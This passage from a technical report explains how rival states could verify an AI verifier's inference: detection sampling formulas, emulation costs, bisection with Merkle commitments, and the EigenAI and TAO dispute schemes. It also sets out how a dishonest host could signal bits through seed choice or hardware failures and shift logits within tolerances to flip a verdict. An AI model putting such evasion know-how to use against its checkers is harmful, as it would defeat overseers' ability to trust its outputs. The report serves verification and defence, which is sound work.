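A host that can pick any of 1,000 seeds can convey about ten bits per reply without causing a mismatch, so both parties still have to contribute to the seed. Hardware failures would let it convey much less in total. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If the host can choose where among 8,000 tokens each failure cuts off a reply, it can signal 13 bits per failure, or roughly a kilobit a day. A host could also claim more failures than it had, but an unusual failure rate would show up in the recorded traffic.

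The most serious gap for the two states is that re-running a request doesn't reveal a false input. If the company removes the page describing the week of heavy computing from the input, both states could re-run the request, match every bit of the output and reach the same wrong verdict.

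## How many runs to check and how to settle a mismatch

Checking can only catch cheating in the runs it covers, and neither state can realistically repeat everything a large data centre does. A random sample is usually enough to expose a host that cheats regularly. When a check finds a mismatch, the parties still have to decide whether the host cheated or the checker's chip rounded differently.

### The detection formula

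Suppose a share p of the host's records are false, and the checker picks k records at random from a much larger number. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of landing on an honest record. All k picks land on honest records with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya calculates the chance of catching a host that falsifies one record in 1,000. With 3,200 checks, the checker has about a 96 per cent chance of finding a false record. With 32,000 checks, detection is practically certain, and the checker has a 96 per cent chance even if the host falsifies only one record in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance takes about 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of records falsified.

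The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of records. OpenRouter's two trillion tokens a day equal about 330 million typical requests. If a host falsified one in 1,000, it would produce 330,000 false records a day, and 3,200 checks would still be enough.

The formula assumes that the host fixes its records before it learns which ones the checker will pick, and that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check within a tolerance exposes only half of the false records, p is effectively halved, and 3,200 checks give an 80 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

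It also assumes that the picks are independent. Cankaya's 3,200 checks are 50 batches of 64 requests each, because recomputing whole batches is efficient. If the host falsifies every output in one batch in 1,000 and none elsewhere, the checker has only 50 independent picks, and its chance of detection falls from 96 per cent to 5 per cent. Testing one request from each of 3,200 batches would restore the 96 per cent, but with ordinary kernels the checker would have to rerun a whole batch for each request, which takes up to 64 times as much computation.

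### Checking a single decisive verdict

Sampling works against a host that cheats often because each forgery gives the checker another chance to catch it. Suppose the AI verifier judges 300 reports a day and a state checks 30 of them at random. If the company forges one report every day, the state has a 10 per cent chance of catching it each day and a 96 per cent chance of catching it at least once in 30 days. A single forgery would have only a 10 per cent chance of being caught, so by the earlier condition for deterrence, it would benefit the company on average unless the penalty were more than nine times the gain.

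A sample is far less likely to include a single forged request in a large service. If one request among 330 million is forged, a sample of 3,200 has about a one in 100,000 chance of including it. A company with something serious to hide may need only one false verdict, so the states should check every verdict that matters to them and use sampling for the data centre's ordinary traffic. Checking every such verdict is feasible because 300 reports of 6,000 tokens each take less than a tenth of the computation of the 3,200-request sample.

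### What the checks cost

Cankaya estimates the cost of checking the sample with an emulator, which calculates on ordinary CPUs what the host's GPUs should have produced. Running a model takes roughly

2 × (weights used per token) × (number of tokens)

operations, since each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The estimate assumes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 100 billion weights per token, more than open-weight models typically used in early 2026. It also assumes a 192-core AMD server CPU with a peak of 27 trillion operations per second. The table shows the lowest and highest cases.

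| | Lowest case | Highest case |
|---|---|---|
| Requests checked per day | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Average tokens per request | 6,000 | 100,000 |
| Operations per day | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 6.4 × 10²⁰ |
| CPUs needed at peak speed | 2 | 275 |
| CPUs needed at 60% of peak speed | 3 | 457 |
| The same with tenfold emulation overhead | 27 | 4,570 |

Cankaya's published range is 3 to 275 CPUs, but only the lower figure allows for CPUs running at 60 per cent of their peak speed. Neither figure includes imitating the GPU's order of additions, which Cankaya expects to multiply the computation by at least ten. With that increase, the paper's summary that tens to hundreds of CPUs would be enough fits the lowest case but not the highest.

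Another reason the highest case is too low is that the formula leaves out the multiplications between activations inside attention, which take more compute as the text grows. For a model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, they would take as much compute as the feed-forward layers at about 12,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens they would make the total several times larger, unless the model used a form of attention that needs less compute.

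Reaching a tenfold overhead will also take good engineering. At the speed of Hawkeye's unoptimised simulator, nearly 700 laptops would need a full day to process 3,200 typical requests to a model with only four billion weights. The state with H100s avoids this overhead because it can re-run the requests on its own chips. The smaller sample is about one hundred-thousandth of OpenRouter's daily computation.

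### Finding where two runs part

When a checker's result differs from the host's, each can accuse the other of getting it wrong, and a neutral referee rules on the dispute. Re-running everything would take a referee with enough computing power to have done the original job. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) credits the cryptographers Canetti, Riva and Rothblum with a solution that requires less computation from the referee. If two parties start from the same input and end with different outputs, there must be a step where they had the same input but produced different outputs. The referee has to recompute only that step.

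*Game of Coding* (2026) illustrates this with a four-step computation. If the parties agree on the results of the first two steps and disagree on the third, the referee repeats the third, regardless of what happened in the fourth.

When a run has many steps, the parties can use bisection to find the first step where their results differ. They compare results at the halfway point. If those match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first half. Each comparison halves the range, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 steps.

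Both parties commit to their intermediate results in advance, usually with a Merkle tree, so that neither can change them later. In this tree of hashes, each bottom entry is the hash of one result, and each entry above is the hash of the two below it. The single hash at the top, the root, commits the party to all its results. To prove that one of 1,024 results belongs to a root, a party needs to reveal only ten other hashes.

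### The 2024 scheme for training

An early application to modern neural networks, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), dealt with training rather than inference. In its scenario, a client pays a company to train a model and suspects that it did something else. An auditor repeats the training, and both the auditor and the company build a Merkle tree from the model's weights at regular intervals. If the roots differ, bisection finds the first interval where the weights differ, and a judge with little computing power can repeat that interval. A trainer that refuses to reveal part of its tree within the time limit fails the audit.

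Bisection would flag an honest trainer as cheating if the auditor's GPU rounded differently from the trainer's. To prevent this, researchers have both sides compute each layer in 64-bit precision and then round to 32 bits, which removes most small differences. Results near a rounding boundary can still round in different directions, so the trainer records which way it rounded them and the auditor does the same. For example, if both were rounding to whole numbers and the trainer rounded 2.4999 down to 2, an auditor who got 2.5001 would also round down to 2.

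The auditor mustn't copy the trainer's rounding direction every time. If the trainer gets 1.9999 and rounds up to 2, an auditor who gets 2.0001 and also rounds up would reach 3. The trainer therefore records a direction only when a result is far enough from its rounded value that the auditor might otherwise round to a different one.

Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on every pairing of three GPU types, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for the language model GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding record for GPT-2 was about 20 megabytes per training step, although the auditor used only around 20 of its entries each step.

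A dishonest trainer that knows which GPU the auditor has can also exploit the record. It can find n results near a boundary on both chips and choose the direction for each, so up to 2ⁿ models would pass. The researchers argue that these models would be nearly the same, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

### Ruling on a single operation

Arun and colleagues extend the search to single operations and apply it to inference as well as training. The parties first find the step where they part. For that step, each then lists every operation with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs. There are three possibilities:

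- If the parties name different operations, the referee looks up which one the agreed model contains.
- If they report different inputs, the referee checks them against the committed weights or an earlier result that both accepted.
- If they differ only in the output, the referee recomputes the operation.

Settling a mismatch this way takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The correct result is upheld as long as at least one of the disputing parties is honest, so the method suits rivals who could never agree on a neutral majority. If every party is dishonest, a wrong result can stand.

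The method requires bit-exact results from every honest party. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library, RepOps, that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. It made inference take 58 per cent longer for a Llama model with one billion weights and 98 per cent longer for one with eight billion, both in FP32 on A100s. It supports only runs that use a single GPU.

### EigenAI

*EigenAI* (February 2026) avoids the search for a faulty operation by repeating the whole request. It comes from a company that sells verifiable AI services to users of blockchains, and its system already runs commercially. The process is "optimistic", meaning that a result stands unless somebody challenges it in time. A challenge works as follows:

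1. The host runs the request with a fixed GPU type, software container and seed. It publishes the encrypted request and reply with a signed receipt that contains their hashes.
2. Anyone may challenge the result before a deadline.
3. A randomly chosen committee re-runs the request on the same type of GPU. The request stays encrypted except inside protected hardware that has proved which software it is running.
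4. Each member votes on whether the reply matches byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds say it does, the host loses money that it deposited beforehand.

The company reports that 10,000 runs on two separate H100 machines, using 1,000 prompts, gave identical hashes of the logits and tokens. It also reports 1.8 per cent added latency for batches of eight requests. According to the detection formula, 10,000 runs would have had a 95 per cent chance of revealing a divergence rate of 0.03 per cent, so the true rate under the tested conditions is probably lower. The engine builds on llama.cpp, whose prompt caches changed results in *Same Request, Different Answer*, so a checker should confirm that those caches are off.

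EigenCloud's blog post *Deterministic Inference Is Here* attributes the mismatch between A100s and H100s to "physics" and says engineers can't get around it. Cankaya's emulator has since shown that getting around it is hard but possible.

The voting rule would be a bigger obstacle for the two states. Any honest member can notice a forgery, but the ruling depends on two thirds of the committee being honest. If slightly more than a third of the members lie, they can convict an honest host. Rival states would struggle to agree on a committee they both trusted that much.

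### TAO's two kinds of bound

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, October 2025) describes tolerance-aware optimistic verification, which lets the host and the checker use different GPUs with ordinary kernels. The method sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the model and accepts any result that falls within that tolerance of the checker's own.

One way to set the region is to calculate the worst possible rounding error. For a sum of n numbers x₁ to xₙ, it is at most

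γ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in FP32. For a sum of 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024. If the absolute values add up to 1,000, the sum could be off by 0.24. In practice some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. If they are independent and average zero, a bound of about 4u√n holds with a probability of at least 99.93 per cent. In this example it allows an error of only 0.015. That guarantee applies to each sum separately, however, and one layer computes millions of sums, so it can't by itself rule out false accusations.

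The other way is to measure how much honest runs differ. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU, including the A100 and the H100. For every operation, they recorded the distribution of differences between GPUs, took the largest value at each percentile and multiplied it by three as a safety margin. Because the limits cover the whole distribution, a host can't shift every number by the largest amount that any single number varied in honest runs. For language models, the measured errors were typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated bounds.

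### How TAO settles a dispute

Before any run, the model's owner commits to the weights, the list of operations and the measured limits. A dispute then goes through these steps:

1. The host publishes a hash that covers the model, the input, the output, and its chip and software.
2. A challenger re-runs the request. If the output differs by more than the measured limits, the challenger opens a dispute.
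3. The host splits the model's operations into consecutive pieces and commits to the inputs and outputs of each.
4. The challenger re-runs the pieces and picks the first one whose output is outside the limits. By doing so, it accepts the host's version of everything before that piece.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 with that piece until one operation remains. A party that misses a deadline loses.
6. If the host's output for that operation breaks the calculated bound, the host loses. Otherwise, a small committee repeats the operation and votes, using the measured limits.

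In step 4, the challenger accepts the host's input to the disputed piece, so both sides compute that piece from the same numbers. This stops harmless differences in earlier layers from counting against the host.

With two pieces per round, disputes took 11 to 13 steps in tests on four models. Disputes over Qwen3-8B took 13, and the challenger had to do 0.46 to 1.00 times the work of one pass through the model. The most work needed for any model was 1.24 passes. When there was no dispute, the software settings slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3 per cent. These tests all used FP32, so they don't show how much work the method would take in BF16, or what differences it would allow there, where honest runs differ much more.

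### How much TAO lets through

Yao and colleagues attacked their own system, TAO, by adding small errors throughout the model, chosen to make it output a different token. With the measured limits, none of the 1,250 attacks on each model worked, and none of 1,000 honest runs led to a dispute. With the calculated bounds, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded up to 2.4 per cent of the time, or 12.6 per cent with the worst-case version, so TAO needs a committee as well as these bounds.

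The perfect score is less reassuring when the verdict is close. The attackers picked their target tokens from the whole vocabulary, and on Qwen3-8B those tokens typically started about 18 to 26 logits behind. The failed attacks still narrowed the gap by about 0.8 logits on average, or by more than 2 when the researchers tripled the limits. If "compliant" and "violation" were only 0.125 logits apart, a host could probably choose the verdict without breaking any limit. *Seal, Then Sample* also notes that no theorem shows how TAO's tolerances for single operations add up across a whole model.

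TAO also requires a challenger with enough computing power to run the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for parties with less computing power. The host commits to every intermediate result, and the checker asks it to reveal those along a few random paths from output to input. This adds milliseconds of work for the host, while a full cryptographic proof takes minutes. In tests on Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, the check detected attempts to pass off one model as another. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has yet shown that the method is secure against a host that can make up any intermediate results it likes. The method is better suited to catching a company that substitutes a cheaper model than to testing one disputed verdict.

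### A dispute from commitment to ruling

The two states can combine these methods. Suppose they have agreed that a particular version of vLLM on an H100 is the reference, that official runs use temperature 0, and that a technical office in a neutral data centre acts as referee. The office has an emulator for the H100.

The company runs the AI verifier on the facility's records, in a batch with forty other requests, and reports "compliant". It publishes a hash of the full record of the run before it learns who will check it. That record includes the input tokens, the reply, the batch log and one late activation.

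The state with H100s rebuilds the batch from the log and feeds in the company's tokens one at a time. Its hash of the late activation matches, and "compliant" has the highest logit at the verdict. As far as this state can tell, the company ran the agreed model on the recorded input.

The state with A100s generates a reply of its own. The text departs from the company's at token 103, where it has "unusual" instead of "consistent", and it ends in "violation". The state opens a dispute, which proceeds as follows:

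1. The state does a teacher-forced replay of the company's reply. Two of the 600 tokens differ from its own top choice, each by a single BF16 step of 0.125. After the company's version of the reasoning, the state's own copy of the model also prefers "compliant", by a wide margin.
2. The state compares its intermediate results at token 103 with the company's. Every operation is within the limits that the parties measured on honest pairs of H100s and A100s.
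3. The state then asks for an exact ruling. Searching for the first unequal bit leads to a matrix multiplication in the first layer, because the two chips already round differently there. The office takes the agreed inputs and emulates that one operation as an H100 would perform it. The result matches the company's.

The office rules that the report is genuine. Neither party cheated, and the conflicting verdicts come from one near tie. Step 3 also shows why the parties need to name a reference. Without one, an exact search between two types of chip would always end at an operation where each party's result was correct for its own hardware.

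Now suppose the AI verifier wrote "violation" and the company changed it to "compliant". The hash of the late activation can still match, but both states find that the logit for "compliant" is 4 lower than the logit for "violation", a gap of 32 BF16 steps. The only disputed operation is choosing the largest logit, which the referee can do by comparing two numbers.

A cleverer company might alter the numbers in block 20 of the model, rather than the text, until the model produces "compliant" by itself. The state with H100s gets a different hash and asks for the hashes of every block's output at every decode step. For a model with 36 blocks and a 600-token reply, these hashes take up about 0.7 megabytes, so the company can send them all at once instead of answering a series of questions. The two sides' hashes match through block 19 of the first altered step. Within block 20, the parties agree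 on the inputs to one matrix multiplication but not on its output. The office recomputes that multiplication and gets the state's result, so the company loses.

| What the company did | State with H100s | State with A100s | First wrong operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the model honestly | Every compared bit matches | Two near ties differ | None |
| Changed the verdict word | Word isn't the top choice | Word is about four logits behind | Choice of the verdict token |
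| Altered numbers in block 20 | Hash differs | May stay within the tolerance | An operation in block 20 |

The A100 state might miss the alteration in block 20 if it relied on tolerances alone, because small changes can add up to almost a logit while staying within TAO's limits. It could catch the company by emulating the whole run, which would take much longer than emulating one operation but could be worthwhile for a single verdict.

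### Who holds the weights

To re-run the AI verifier, both states need its complete weights or access to a neutral data centre that has them. The company has them too. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that only auditors whom the owner trusts can check a secret model. Yao and colleagues likewise limit TAO to open models or to checkers with permission to run the model. For a disputed matrix multiplication, the referee needs only one matrix of weights, a Merkle proof that the matrix belongs to the agreed model, and the inputs to that operation.

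The re-run also needs the facility's records, which the states don't want to show each other. They could run their checks inside the neutral data centre and release only the results. EigenAI's protected hardware serves the same purpose, but both states would have to trust its manufacturer.

### Rules to agree on beforehand

The parties should agree on the rules before a mismatch occurs, because afterwards each will favour the rule that gives it the verdict it wants. The reference should specify the exact chip, software versions and kernel settings, and whether a real chip's result or the emulator's counts if they differ. The parties also need deadlines for opening a dispute and for producing intermediate results. Otherwise the company could delay a damaging verdict indefinitely by not answering.

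The parties should also agree in advance on tolerances for any check that isn't bit-exact. The agreement should require new measurements before the company upgrades its chips or software, so that nobody has to decide during a dispute whether the tolerances are out of date.

Borderline verdicts need a separate rule, because the verdict in a genuine report can depend on which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed tie-break for tokens whose logits are within an agreed margin, such as alphabetical order or a choice based on a hash of public data. Alphabetical order would always favour "compliant" over "violation". A hash would be fair, but it would decide a question of national security at random. Both rules also create a new borderline case, because rounding can determine whether a gap falls just inside or just outside the margin.

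A safer rule is to treat such a verdict as inconclusive and send the case to human inspectors. Checking only the gap at the verdict itself can miss these cases, because in the example the near tie was at token 103 and the final word was clear. The parties could go back to each near tie in the reply, switch to the runner-up token and let the AI verifier finish the text from there. At the rate Cooper and colleagues measured, a 600-token reply has about seven or eight gaps of 0.125 or less, so this would take about that many extra runs. If they all end in "compliant", the verdict doesn't depend on any one of those near ties. If some end in "violation", the inspectors should examine the facility's week of heavy computing themselves.
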